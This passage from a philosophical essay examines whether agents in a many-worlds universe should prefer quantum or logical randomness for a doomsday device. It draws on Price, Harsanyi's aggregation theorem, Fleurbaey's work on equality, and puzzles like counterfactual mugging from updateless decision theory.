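Sebens and Carroll acknowledge that this works only if each successor cares only about her own branch. Suppose the successors care instead about their average wealth, and a second measurement splits the losing branch in two. The average gain of $5 becomes a loss of about $3.33 because there are now two losers for one winner, even though the second measurement had nothing to do with the bet. Weighting the successors by branch weight would remove this reversal, but people may also care about other branches in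 ways that don't involve averages. For example, someone may want no branch to contain a miserable copy of her. Sebens and Carroll also think that Diachronic Consistency cannot be right as stated, because it condemns some agents who act reasonably when somebody duplicates them.

Their derivation does not change the doomsday preference, because an inhabitant who has not seen the outcome has an even chance of survival under either coin.

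### Preferences about the whole

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Decisions, Decisions* (2008) that many worlds gives people something new to care about. If there is one world, only the actual result can matter, because the others don't exist. If all the results happen, an agent may have preferences about the whole collection. The rule "maximise the weighted average" is one way of ranking collections of branches. Someone who ranks them differently has different preferences and has not misapplied the rule, and rationality requires her to act on her own preferences. Price adds that the proof can hardly be grounds for dismissing such preferences, because it relies on the agent's attitude to the total physical state when it treats two acts with the same final state as equally good.

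In Price's main example, a shark bites off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to copy his left leg and attach the copy in place of the missing one. He accepts a small risk of ending up with no legs. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. He is much less happy with this arrangement, and it would not comfort him to hear that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

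In the ordinary case, Price explains, he can disregard the legless man because a low probability means the man almost certainly will not exist. If many worlds is true, the man exists however small the weight of his branch. Defenders of the Born rule therefore have to explain why real suffering should count for less when it occurs in a branch of small weight, and Price doesn't think they have done so.

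He suggests some principles that agents might follow instead:

- Do not knowingly let any descendant fall below a certain level for the sake of modest gains to others.
- Accept unequal good luck more readily than unequal bad luck. An agent might buy lottery tickets, at a trivial cost to most of her descendants, to make sure that one of them hits the jackpot.
- Accept fewer descendants in return for better lives, as in quantum Russian roulette, where the player dies in most branches and is rich in the rest.

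These principles favour different coins. The photon-triggered doomsday device is certain to kill people in half the branches, while the digit device may kill nobody, so the first principle seems to favour the logical coin. The lottery principle favours the indexical coin, because a ticket that depends on a digit of pi may win in no branch at all. Price's objection means that the agent's utility function need not be linear, but it does not determine which way the function should curve.

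Price also gives an example that directly conflicts with Diachronic Consistency. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Six children do better under the second will and none does worse, but many people would call it worse because it is unjust. Greaves replied at a panel discussion in 2007 that in questions of justice the recipients are different people, whereas all the successors in a branching world are the agent herself. Price denies that this matters. If he were making a decision that affected a group of children and learned that he would be reincarnated as one of them, he could go on caring about all of them as before, and no principle of rationality would require him to base the decision on the one he would become. Even if fairness between separate people gave no guidance about branching, he could still have preferences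 about how his successors' lives compare.

### Schwarz on payoffs and a reader's reply

Wolfgang Schwarz, whose permissive view of outcomes was described earlier, raises a related objection to Deutsch and Wallace in *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*. He argues that they attach value to simple events such as receiving ten euros, whereas people also value whole histories, the welfare of others and events long after their own deaths.

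Schwarz compares the theorem to a model in which economists value a life by adding up its benefits, with later ones discounted. One axiom of that model is that starting two histories with the same event never changes which of them a person prefers. But Schwarz prefers a glass of wine to a glass of water before bed, unless he has just drunk a bottle of vodka. Diachronic Consistency is a similar assumption about branches, since it lets an agent judge what happens in one branch without considering the others.

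Schwarz presents a dilemma for Wallace's assumption that the value of a physical process depends only on the game it realises, meaning the state, the measurement and the payoffs. If the payoffs are only money, the assumption is false, because two processes that pay the same sum may differ in how much carbon dioxide they release or in whether they kill the agent's family. If the payoffs include everything the agent cares about, each game specifies an entire branching universe. No two processes then realise the same game, and the axioms that compare them no longer make sense. Schwarz adds that an agent should judge a bet by what she values now. She might prefer to receive money in branches of low weight, or care about branches in which she does not exist.

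A commenter signing as Alastair answered part of this. He read Wallace's payoffs as including everything that matters in a branch's future, so carbon dioxide and dead relatives count. But he thought the general point was harder to answer, and illustrated it with an example from Adam Elga. Someone might prefer being an astronaut to being a philosopher, yet like best to be an astronaut in one branch and a philosopher in another. If such preferences are coherent, they are a serious problem for the proof.

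According to the same reader, Wallace would probably say that these preferences are incoherent, because a genuine desire must be one that some physical process could satisfy. His example of a failed desire is wanting to date someone with an odd number of molecules in her body. This reply would work against a desire for a certain number of branches, since there is no such number, but it is weak against preferences about weight, which physical processes can satisfy. A half-silvered mirror gives half the weight to astronauts and half to philosophers, and a photon-triggered device just as reliably leaves someone alive in branches with half the weight.

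Defenders also have a broader reply that does not involve defending each axiom separately. Saunders complains that critics judge the theorem in isolation, when branch weights also explain why long runs of measurements have the frequencies they do and why experimenters can only estimate chances from such runs. If weights do everything else that chances do, he argues, they are chances, and the theorem explains why they should guide decisions. This makes it natural to treat a photon like a fair coin. But a coin toss has only one result, while all the branches are equally real even if their weights are called chances.

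In his 2026 restatement, Wallace argues that no rival theory reproduces more than a small part of what quantum theory predicts, so philosophers should revise their assumptions about probability instead of rejecting the physics. He lists Price among the writers who assess many worlds by such assumptions. He is more cautious about the theorem than he was in 2009, and says only that branch weights offer "the possibility" of deriving the link between chance and belief from weaker premises.

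That is a reasonable reply to someone who rejects many worlds because probability seems mysterious in it, but it does not answer Price's objection, which applies to people who accept every branch that Wallace describes. The more confident they are that the legless man exists, the more reason they have to ask whether his branch's small weight justifies ignoring him.

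## Do the interests of the individual copies support the preference?

Price's legless man and the people threatened by a doomsday device all have a stake in what happens to them, so perhaps the choice of coin should depend on which one they would want for their own sakes. But each has the same chance of survival with either coin, and this fact, combined with a theorem from welfare economics, gives an argument against Garrabrant's preference.

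### Two copies

Suppose the device threatens two copies of one person. If a distant digit of pi controls it, either both copies survive or neither does. If a photon controls it, exactly one copy survives, and each gives herself an even chance of surviving.

| Coin and result | Probability | First copy | Second copy | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical, digit odd | 1/2 | Dies | Dies | 0 |
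| Logical, digit even | 1/2 | Survives | Survives | 2 |
| Indexical, first copy unlucky | 1/2 | Dies | Survives | 1 |
| Indexical, second copy unlucky | 1/2 | Survives | Dies | 1 |

With either coin, each copy dies in one row and survives in the other. A copy who cares only about her own survival is therefore indifferent between the coins. If both copies are indifferent, a rule that respects their preferences and considers nothing else must rank the coins equally.

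The last two rows simplify the photon case. Under many worlds, the device destroys a particular branch, so one copy is doomed from the start but doesn't know it. The crossed device from the previous section matches these rows better because the digit determines which branch it destroys, and therefore which copy survives. Anyone who respects the copies' indifference must rank the crossed device equal to the logical coin. If they also treat the copies alike, they should rank it equal to the indexical coin, since one copy dies and one lives either way. The argument therefore depends on impartiality between the copies as well as respect for their preferences.

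### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the argument a general form in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem concerns prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes for a whole group of people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state it with three assumptions:

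- Each person's evaluation of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The moral evaluation of prospects satisfies them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better (Ex-Ante Pareto).

It follows that moral utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Mongin (1994) writes this as u = Σ a<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub> + b, where a<sub>i</sub> is the weight of person i and b is a constant.

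The two-copy case shows where the sum comes from. Let moral utility be 1 if both copies survive, w if only the first does, v if only the second does, and 0 if neither does. The expected utility is then ½w + ½v for the crossed device and ½ for the logical coin. Each copy is indifferent between the two, so Ex-Ante Pareto requires ½w + ½v = ½, or w + v = 1. If the copies count equally, w and v are both ½. Saving one copy is then worth exactly half as much as saving both, so losing everyone cannot be more than twice as bad as losing half.

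The same method works for outcomes between life and death. Suppose the first copy could survive with an injury, and she considers this as good as an 80 percent chance of surviving unharmed. If the second copy is dead in any case, only the first copy's view matters, so her injured survival has a moral utility of 0.8w. Let x be the moral utility of the outcome in which the first copy survives injured and the second survives unharmed. Neither copy minds whether she gets her good outcome together with the other or instead of her, as long as her own chance of it is one half. Therefore ½x = ½(0.8w) + ½v, so x = 0.8w + v = 0.9.

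Harsanyi originally assumed only that the moral evaluation is indifferent whenever everyone is. He noted that, without another postulate, some people's utilities could have negative weights. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, his proof also assumed that any outcome for one person can occur with any outcome for another, which he made explicit only in 1992. The coins meet this condition because the table contains all four combinations of life and death.

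The copies also need to agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that under risk, when the probabilities are given, society can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the result is known, but that under uncertainty it can't always do so. Two copies with the same evidence and computing power should agree about the digit. But if one has calculated it, she is no longer indifferent, and the argument fails.

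The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for instance, the sum is higher when two people get five units each than when one gets ten and the other gets none. Philosophers call ranking outcomes by such a sum prioritarianism, because it gives priority to the worse off. Prioritarianism does not justify a preference between the coins, because it takes the square root of each copy's well-being before adding. Each copy still contributes one fixed amount if she lives and another if she dies. To prefer the indexical coin, an agent has to apply the square root to the total instead.

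Such an agent may override the copies' preferences as well as their indifference. The square-root agent described earlier chose to save 30 percent of the copies for certain over an even logical chance of saving everyone, although every copy would prefer the even chance for herself. To remain an expected utility maximiser, the agent must either reject Ex-Ante Pareto for prospects or appeal to a value that belongs to no individual.

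### Values that belong to nobody

Harsanyi intended his Pareto condition to exclude "impersonal cultural values". But many people would say that the end of humanity is bad for more reasons than the deaths it involves. Suppose that an agent's utility is 0.8 times the share of copies that survive, plus 0.2 if anyone survives. The indexical coin then has an expected utility of 0.6, and the logical coin 0.5. This agent treats each copy's survival as equally important, however many others survive, and prefers the indexical coin only because it guarantees that humanity continues somewhere.

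Knowledge may be a better example. If mathematicians in one branch keep the proof of a great theorem, humanity has not entirely lost it, and a second branch with the same proof seems to add less than the first. An agent who values this kind of achievement for its own sake has a reason to make sure at least one branch survives.

A critic can reply that spare copies usually matter because of what people can do with them. Scholars can restore a burned library's books from copies elsewhere, and survivors on one planet can resettle another. Branches cannot help each other in this way. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, makes a similar criticism of "catastrophe avoidance", the idea that society should avoid risks that could harm everyone at once. He thinks this idea appeals to us only because a disaster for one generation may endanger the next. If the calculation already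 includes future generations, there is no further harm to count.

Fleurbaey's explanation accounts for much of the doomsday intuition. A branch that ends loses its own future, and the two coins destroy the same share of futures on average. But he assumes a fixed population, and the device also determines whether future people exist. Someone who is never born has no prospects, so a Pareto condition does not cover them. Caring that there are people at all may therefore have to be an impersonal concern, and the agent in the example can have it without mistaking branches for neighbouring planets.

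### Equality before and after

The other response is to give less weight to people's indifference between prospects. Fleurbaey compares two prospects for Ann and Bob. In one, a coin toss gives 4 units of well-being to one of them and nothing to the other. In the other, each gets 2 for certain. Both people are indifferent, but anyone evaluating the toss knows that it will leave one of them with nothing. If Ann and Bob knew the result, they would disagree about which prospect was better. Fleurbaey argues that following Ex-Ante Pareto means respecting only their "ignorant preferences", and that an evaluator may give priority to the person who will lose.

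He admits that someone who believes in an indeterministic world may not want to call this ignorance. But the label fits the copies well, because many worlds is deterministic and a copy who hasn't looked yet doesn't know which branch she is in.

Equality here can mean equal chances before the result (*ex ante*) or equal outcomes after it (*ex post*). The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin for a prize is better than giving it to Ann outright, because the toss also gives Bob a chance. He was concerned with *ex ante* equality. The toss does not change *ex post* equality, since only one person wins either way. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) draws the same distinction for dangers to the public. The logical coin and the crossed device both give the copies equal chances, so *ex ante* equality favours neither device. *Ex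 post* equality favours the logical coin, because it gives both copies the same outcome.

Fleurbaey thinks that *ex ante* equality cannot be all that matters. He imagines a change in the climate that will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse. Either result leaves the world much more unequal and worse overall. If the possible gains and losses balance for each person in advance, someone who considers only *ex ante* equality has to call the change harmless, even though they know its result will be bad.

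Under his own criterion, the evaluator first finds, for each possible result, the level of well-being that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. She then averages these levels over the possible results. One version finds each level by averaging the square roots of people's well-being and squaring the answer. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, one survivor out of two gives (½)², or ¼. The indexical coin therefore scores ¼, while the logical coin scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. For a surviving share m, the formula gives m², the convex utility function discussed earlier, so a concern for equal outcomes is one reason for having such a function.

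Fleurbaey derives the two-step form from three conditions. First, the evaluator must prefer one prospect to another if its outcome is better whatever happens. Second, the evaluator must prefer one riskless outcome to another if everyone is better off in it. Third, if everyone shares the same fate whatever happens, the evaluator must follow their unanimous preferences about the risk.

These conditions also create a problem for anyone who prefers the indexical coin, because under them the preference amounts to a taste for inequality. It requires one survivor out of two to be as good as giving each copy the same fraction of a full life, where that fraction is above ½. If the fraction is 0.707, as the square-root agent's figures imply, the agent would rather give one copy a full life and the other nothing than give each copy 70 percent.

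An agent with an impersonal value can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the condition about shared fates. Suppose that both copies could live at a level of 0.45 for certain, or take an even chance of both living at level 1 or both dying. Each copy prefers the gamble. But if the agent's utility is 0.8 times the copies' level, plus 0.2 if anyone survives, the certain option scores 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.56 and the gamble scores 0.5. The agent would therefore choose the option that guarantees humanity's survival, even though everyone alive prefers the gamble.

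### Three ways to lose one person

Keeney's conflict between equity and catastrophe aversion, described earlier, also involves the spread of possible deaths. He adds that common measures, such as the expected number of deaths and the average risk per person, do not promote equity. These measures are also the same for both coins. But his result assumes that people's risks are independent, whereas the coins differ only in how the copies' risks are correlated. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend the result to dependent risks and derive the conditions under which more correlation between two risks makes a situation more catastrophic.

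Fleurbaey compares three hazards that each kill one of two people on average. The last two columns show the utility lost to each hazard, first under his criterion with square roots and then for an agent whose utility is the square root of the surviving share.

| Hazard | Chance that somebody dies | Chance that both die | Loss by Fleurbaey's criterion | Loss for the square-root agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
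| Exactly one person dies | 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Each faces an independent risk of 1/2 | 75% | 25% | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| Both die or neither does | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two columns rank the hazards in opposite orders. Fleurbaey finds it "especially intuitive" that a hazard with a good chance of sparing everybody is less bad than one that is certain to kill. He concedes that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that kills either everyone or no one to independent risks, but attributes this to the illusion of catastrophe avoidance. His first intuition may not be widely shared. In the survey by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), most people preferred one certain death to independent risks with the same average number of deaths.

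### Copies who are not at risk

Fleurbaey acknowledges a difficulty with his criterion. Suppose Bob has 2 units for certain, and Ann can choose between a sure 2 and an even chance of 4 or nothing. Ann is indifferent, and her choice doesn't affect Bob. If Ann were alone, the criterion would rank her options equally. With Bob present, the square-root version scores the gamble at about 1.71 and the sure option at 2, because the gamble is certain to leave the two of them unequal.

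In practice, the people who face no risk are the dead, and it seems odd that the welfare of past generations should affect which risks the living may take. Fleurbaey therefore considers a weaker Pareto condition, which applies only when some people share a risk equally and everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk. The evaluator must then follow the unanimous preference of those who share the risk. Suppose she also accepts that one prospect is better than another if it turns out better whatever happens. Fleurbaey proves that she must then maximise a weighted sum of expected utilities. If the weights are equal, she must be indifferent between the coins.

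This is a stronger argument for indifference than Harsanyi's because it does not depend on respecting preferences for a gamble that is certain to leave losers. Fleurbaey calls it "quite serious". It counts equally against preferring the logical coin for the sake of equality and against preferring the indexical coin to ensure survival somewhere. The choice of coin cannot affect branches that separated from ours long ago and in which nobody built a device, so those branches resemble past generations.

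Fleurbaey replies that it is reasonable to worry about future people being worse off than their ancestors, much as principles of sustainability require. That reply is somewhat persuasive when the people being compared live in the same history. It is harder to see why the welfare of people in a branch that nobody here can reach should affect which risks we take.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi also argued for adding up utilities by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place. According to his 1955 paper, she must judge each place by the tastes of the person who occupies it, not by her own. One prospect is morally better than another if she would prefer it. If she maximises expected utility, she ranks prospects by the average of everyone's utilities, which gives the same ranking as their sum when the population is fixed.

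Two copies have the same tastes, so taking on the other person's is easy. Either coin gives the observer an even chance of survival, so she is indifferent between them. This assumes that she treats uncertainty about whom she will become the same way she treats any other risk.

Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010) question this assumption in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*. The observer faces an imaginary identity lottery over whom she becomes ("accidents of birth") and real outcome lotteries over what happens to that person ("life chances"). Harsanyi's utilitarianism follows if she must be indifferent between the two kinds of lottery, which requires her to ignore fairness and people's differing attitudes to risk. Allowing her to distinguish them leads to a broader theory, which Grant and colleagues call generalised utilitarianism.

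In a simple form of this theory, the observer calculates each person's expected utility, applies an increasing function φ to it, and then averages over the people she might become. Copies have the same attitude to risk, so fairness is the main remaining reason for a curved φ. Suppose that the photon's wiring dooms the first copy:

| Device | First copy's chance | Second copy's chance | Score if φ is the square root | Score if φ is the square |
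|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexical | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crossed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.707 | 0.25 |
| Logical | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.707 | 0.25 |

An observer who cares about fairness in Diamond's sense uses a concave φ, such as the square root, and prefers the logical coin because it gives both copies a chance. Only an observer with a convex φ would support Garrabrant's choice, and she would also rather give Ann the prize outright than toss a coin for it. Her reason would still differ from his. She considers each copy's chance and not how many survive, so she ranks the crossed device equal to the logical coin, even though the crossed device guarantees a survivor, as the indexical coin does.

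These scores treat the indexical coin as an identity lottery. Harsanyi's observer may know everything that will happen to everyone except which of these people she will be, just as a copy in a sealed room may know everything about the branches except which one is hers. But the copy is really uncertain until she opens the door, while the observer's uncertainty is a device for thinking impartially. Harsanyi stipulates that the observer's chances are equal, whereas a copy who may be in a light or a heavy branch needs a reason for her probabilities.

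The resemblance is weaker before the photon reaches the mirror. The observer will become only one of the people she considers, but on Greaves's account both successors will be the agent, so there is no lottery over which of them the agent becomes. If branch weights are chances, as Saunders holds, they may give the agent a genuine life chance of one half. The indexical coin would then score φ(½), like the other two devices, and the observer would be indifferent between the coins whatever the shape of φ.

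## Does the preference survive learning and further thought?

A person chooses the indexical coin before the photon lands and before anyone computes the digit. Her reason for choosing it should still seem good after she learns more. If her utility function is concave, this depends on whether she keeps counting the branches she turns out not to be in.

### A choice that reverses

Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the surviving share m. A photon has split the world into two groups of branches with equal weight. The first group is safe, but the second faces a disaster, and the agent there must choose between two rescue devices. The logical device has a 60 percent chance of saving the whole second group, and the indexical device is certain to save half of it.

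| What the agent counts | Logical device | Indexical device | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the endangered half, rescaled to 1 | 0.6 × √1 + 0.4 × √0 = 0.6 | √½ ≈ 0.707 | Indexical |
| Both halves | 0.6 × √1 + 0.4 × √½ ≈ 0.883 | √¾ ≈ 0.866 | Logical |

When the logical device's chance of success is between 54.3 and 70.7 percent, an agent in the endangered group picks the indexical device if it treats its own group as the whole world, and the logical device if it counts both halves. Counting the safe half guarantees that m is at least ½, where the square-root curve is much flatter than near zero, so the agent accepts more risk.

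Before the photon lands, the agent wants its successors in the endangered group to use the logical device. If those successors ignore the safe half, they will do the opposite, which lowers each inhabitant's chance of survival from 60 to 50 percent. The agent would give up nearly 3 percent of the total branch weight, taken from the safe half, to stop them. The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls such conflicts between an agent's desires at different times dynamic inconsistency, and presents updateless decision theory as a way to deal with them.

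Linear utility avoids the reversal. Counting only the endangered half, the logical device scores 0.6 and the indexical device 0.5. Counting both halves, they score 0.8 and 0.75. Including the safe half divides each score by two and then adds 0.5, which cannot change their order.

Some concave functions avoid the reversal in this example but not in others. If u(m) = 1 − (1 − m)², the agent picks the indexical device whether or not it counts the safe half. But if the first group has already perished, the same agent picks the indexical device when it counts only its own half (0.75 against 0.6) and the logical device when it counts everything (0.45 against 0.4375). The square-root agent's choice does not reverse in that case. Only a linear function gives the same ranking under both ways of counting for all gambles of this kind, whether the other branches are safe or lost.

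A square-root agent can also avoid the reversal by continuing to count the safe half. After it learns that it is in the endangered group, m will still be 1 or ½ with the logical device and ¾ with the indexical one. The scores stay at 0.883 and 0.866, so the agent carries out its original plan.

This is a problem for the strong form of Garrabrant's preference. As explained earlier, the preference weakens if an agent counts branches that separated from ours long ago, and it can stay strong if the agent counts only branches that descend from its present situation. But that situation changes with every photon, so an agent that updates which branches it counts each time will keep reversing its plans. It could instead count the branches that descend from its situation at some fixed past date, but it would need a reason for choosing that date.

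### The loaded gun

A puzzle in Vladimir Nesov's *No Anthropic Evidence* shows the same effect over many rounds. Someone tosses a coin, hides the result, and loads a gun if it landed tails. In each round, you may then quit or toss a coin of your own. If your coin lands heads, you go on to the next round. If it lands tails, the trigger is pulled, which kills you if the gun is loaded and sets you free if it isn't. If you quit, you face a 75 percent chance of being shot on the way out, however the original coin landed. The puzzle is whether to quit after tossing 1,000 heads in a row.

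Nesov argues that a run of 1,000 heads is not evidence that the gun is loaded, even though a loaded gun would have killed you on tails. The run has a probability of 1/2<sup>1000</sup> whether or not the gun is loaded, so the chance that it is loaded is still 50 percent. Continuing to play therefore carries at most a 50 percent risk of death, which is better than 75 percent.

A commenter replied that the right decision depends on the coins and on the player's utility. If all the coins are quantum or all are logical, you should never quit. If the original coin is logical and the later ones are quantum, you should never quit if your utility is linear in branch weight. But if your utility is logarithmic, so that losing half of your remaining branches is equally bad however many remain, you should quit as soon as your first toss lands heads.

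Another reader disputed this. The reader calculated a death rate of 62.5 percent for quitting after one head and 50 percent for never quitting, and objected that these rates are fixed, so taking a logarithm cannot change which is larger. To check the sums, suppose the game lasts ten rounds, the original coin is a digit of pi, and everything else is quantum, including the shot on the way out:

| Plan | Share alive if loaded | Share alive if not loaded | Average share | Average √m | Average log<sub>2</sub> m |
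|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Quit after one head | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.572 | −1.84 |
| Quit after two heads | 0.0625 | 0.8125 | 0.4375 | 0.576 | −2.15 |
| Never quit | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5005 | 0.516 | −5 |

The reader's death rates are correct, and an agent with linear utility should never quit. But the rates are averages over two logical possibilities, and an agent with logarithmic utility must take the logarithm within each possibility before averaging. Tossing once and quitting on heads is then the best plan in the table, and plans that quit later do worse, so the commenter's advice is right. The reader's objection would hold if the original coin were also quantum, because m would then certainly equal the average.

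If all the coins are logical, m is either 0 or 1, and never quitting gives the better chance that m is 1. A literal logarithm cannot represent this preference because it assigns minus infinity to every plan that might leave no survivors.

The reader also complained that the logarithm exaggerates the value of tiny shares and ignores the half of the branches where the gun is empty. The first complaint has some merit, but the square-root agent should also quit, after two heads. The second misdescribes the case, because when a digit decides whether the gun is loaded, the gun is empty in every branch or in none.

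Another participant defended quitting with a comparison from investment theory. A 20 percent chance of losing $100 can be better than a 10 percent chance if the less likely loss would come exactly when you are poorest. If the gun is loaded, a player who has seen 1,000 heads is among very few surviving copies. If it is not loaded, the group that has seen 1,000 heads is equally small, but nearly everyone else is alive. An agent may care more about saving a quarter of the group in the first case than about losing three quarters of it in the second.

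These plans require the agent to keep counting the branches where its coin landed tails. Suppose it instead discards them after each toss and rescales the rest to 1. After one head, it faces the original game with one round fewer. Quitting immediately scores −2 on the logarithmic scale, while tossing once more and quitting on heads scores −1.84, so it tosses. The same comparison recurs after every head until the last few rounds, when playing to the end is even better. The agent therefore keeps postponing quitting and ends up following the plan that scores −5. The square-root agent also keeps postponing quitting.

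Another reader changed the probabilities and so recommended quitting. On this reader's view, if the original coin is not quantum and the later coins are, you should reason as though you were drawn at random from the survivors. After two heads, every survivor of a loaded gun has seen two heads, but only a quarter of the survivors of an empty gun have. The probability that the gun is loaded therefore rises to 4/5, so continuing gives a 20 percent chance of surviving to the end, less than the 25 percent from quitting. The square-root plan also leads to quitting, but for a different reason. This reader's calculation also leaves out that you are less likely to survive two tosses if the gun is loaded (the chance is 1/4, compared with 1 if the gun is empty).

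### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's earlier puzzle, counterfactual mugging, tests whether an agent should still act on the odds of a bet after losing it. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* describes the original version, in which Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, so paying will gain you nothing.

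Before the toss, an agent committed to paying can expect

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

on average, and an agent that will refuse can expect nothing. Someone who re-evaluates after tails sees only the loss of $100 and keeps her money. An updateless agent pays because it still follows the policy that was best before the toss.

If the coin flip is decided by measuring a photon and the many-worlds interpretation is true, the agent has a further reason to pay, because a counterpart in another branch actually receives $10,000 if the agent is the kind of person who pays. Paying is then a small sacrifice that comes with a large benefit to someone else, which is reasonable for anyone who cares enough about her counterparts.

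The choice of coin can also matter before the toss. Suppose an agent has $100, and its utility is the square root of its average wealth over all branches. With a photon, it should commit to paying if the prize is above $100, because doing so is certain to raise its average wealth. With a digit of pi, it should commit only if the prize is above $300, because it would risk having nothing in every branch.

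In the logical version, Omega reports that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 had it been even. The expected gain is again $4,950 for an agent that gives each parity a probability of 1/2, but now no branch contains a counterpart with $10,000.

Omega's task is also harder to define. The 10,001st digit is 5, so in a mugging over that digit Omega has to work out what the agent would do if an odd digit were even. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* proposes that Omega edit the agent's program. Suppose the program computes the digit and pays only if it is odd. Omega changes the result of the parity check from "true" to "false" and runs the rest. The edited program does not pay, so the agent gets no prize.

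A commenter asked whether Omega could do the same with "0 is odd". The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what a given program would do if a false arithmetic statement were true, so the result depends on how Omega is programmed. There is an objective answer to what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even, but this works only if the agent does not calculate the digit. If it did, it would find that the digit is odd and conclude that Omega had lied.

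A participant in another discussion suggested that Omega should treat the agent as one that pays if "the digit is even, therefore the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, therefore the agent does not pay". (Both statements are provable if the digit is odd, since anything follows from a falsehood.) Someone objected that this seems to penalise an agent because a digit happens to have a short proof. The reply was that a logical coin should be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent, since nobody would have committed to a bet on whether 1 equals 1.

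### Writing a program that will know the answer

One can argue for honouring logical odds without caring about impossible worlds. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that must write a program to face the mugging on its behalf. The coin is the parity of the millionth digit of pi, which the AI cannot compute but the program will be able to. The program's gains and losses go to the AI.

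The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. If the program pays, the AI wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if the digit is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi at all should accept those terms. The program will therefore hand over $100 even though it can prove that the digit is even, and the proof may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

Decision theorists who think an agent should do whatever it would have committed itself to do must then say that an agent facing the mugging in person should also pay. The agent would need permanent odds for mathematical claims and would have to keep following them even after disproving some of the claims. The essay describes this as startling, since the agent would keep accepting bargains that help its copies in worlds it has proved impossible.

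One commenter thought the comparison with photons fails. An updateless agent evaluates a strategy over a fixed collection of worlds, and it learns only where it is in that collection when it finds out where a photon went. If it finds out a digit, it learns what the worlds are like or which of them belong in the collection, so the value of the whole strategy changes, even for an agent that never discards a branch. The commenter was unsure how to balance the views from before and after the discovery, but leaned towards refusing to pay.

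This is a principled reason to treat the two coins differently, and it fits the view that indexical weights express concern and logical odds express belief. But the AI in the example still gains $4,950 on average by writing a program that pays, so an agent that expects to refuse would still have an incentive to rewrite itself.

Sometimes the agent can find real beneficiaries instead of impossible ones. The essay grew out of Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, in which you are an agent that wants only paperclips. Omega has computed that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it has put you in control of a universe that can produce 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>20</sup> staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>10</sup> staples. That agent now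 asks you to hand over control, because before learning the digit you would both have agreed to swap.

A reader of the later essay thought you should agree because similar games presumably take place in many universes, with the roles reversed in about half of them. If you and agents like you cooperate, the others will make paperclips elsewhere. This makes the bargain indexical rather than logical. The argument does not work if the digit decides the roles in every universe, which is the case the original problem is meant to isolate.

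The doomsday device does not raise this problem, because updating on logic causes trouble only when someone rewards or punishes the agent for what it would have done had the digit been different. Here, what happens if the digit is odd does not depend on what the agent would do if it were even, and the agent averages linearly over the two possibilities. Dropping a refuted possibility therefore removes a term the agent can no longer affect and leaves the ranking of the remaining options unchanged. For example, a square-root agent might plan to compute the digit first, wire the device to it if the digit is safe, and otherwise use the photon. This plan's expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.707, or about 0.854, compared with 0.707 for using the photon regardless. An updateless agent can adopt this plan too, because a policy may depend on what the agent calculates.

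### When to stop honouring old odds

An agent that never updates on what it learns about logic has to rely on its earliest probabilities, which may be terrible. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. Nobody would want to be permanently bound by commitments based on such prices.

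Their proposal begins with a counterfactual mugging that uses a biased coin. Omega picks the bias uniformly at random and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If the official toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

Whether the agent should pay depends on how Omega makes its prediction. In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing the same practice tosses. The agent should then use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, this probability is 11/12, so it should refuse. In the other version, the chance of receiving the $100 equals the agent's overall probability of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay even after ten heads,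 because being willing to pay in that case raises its expected prize whenever the coin lands tails, whatever the practice tosses were.

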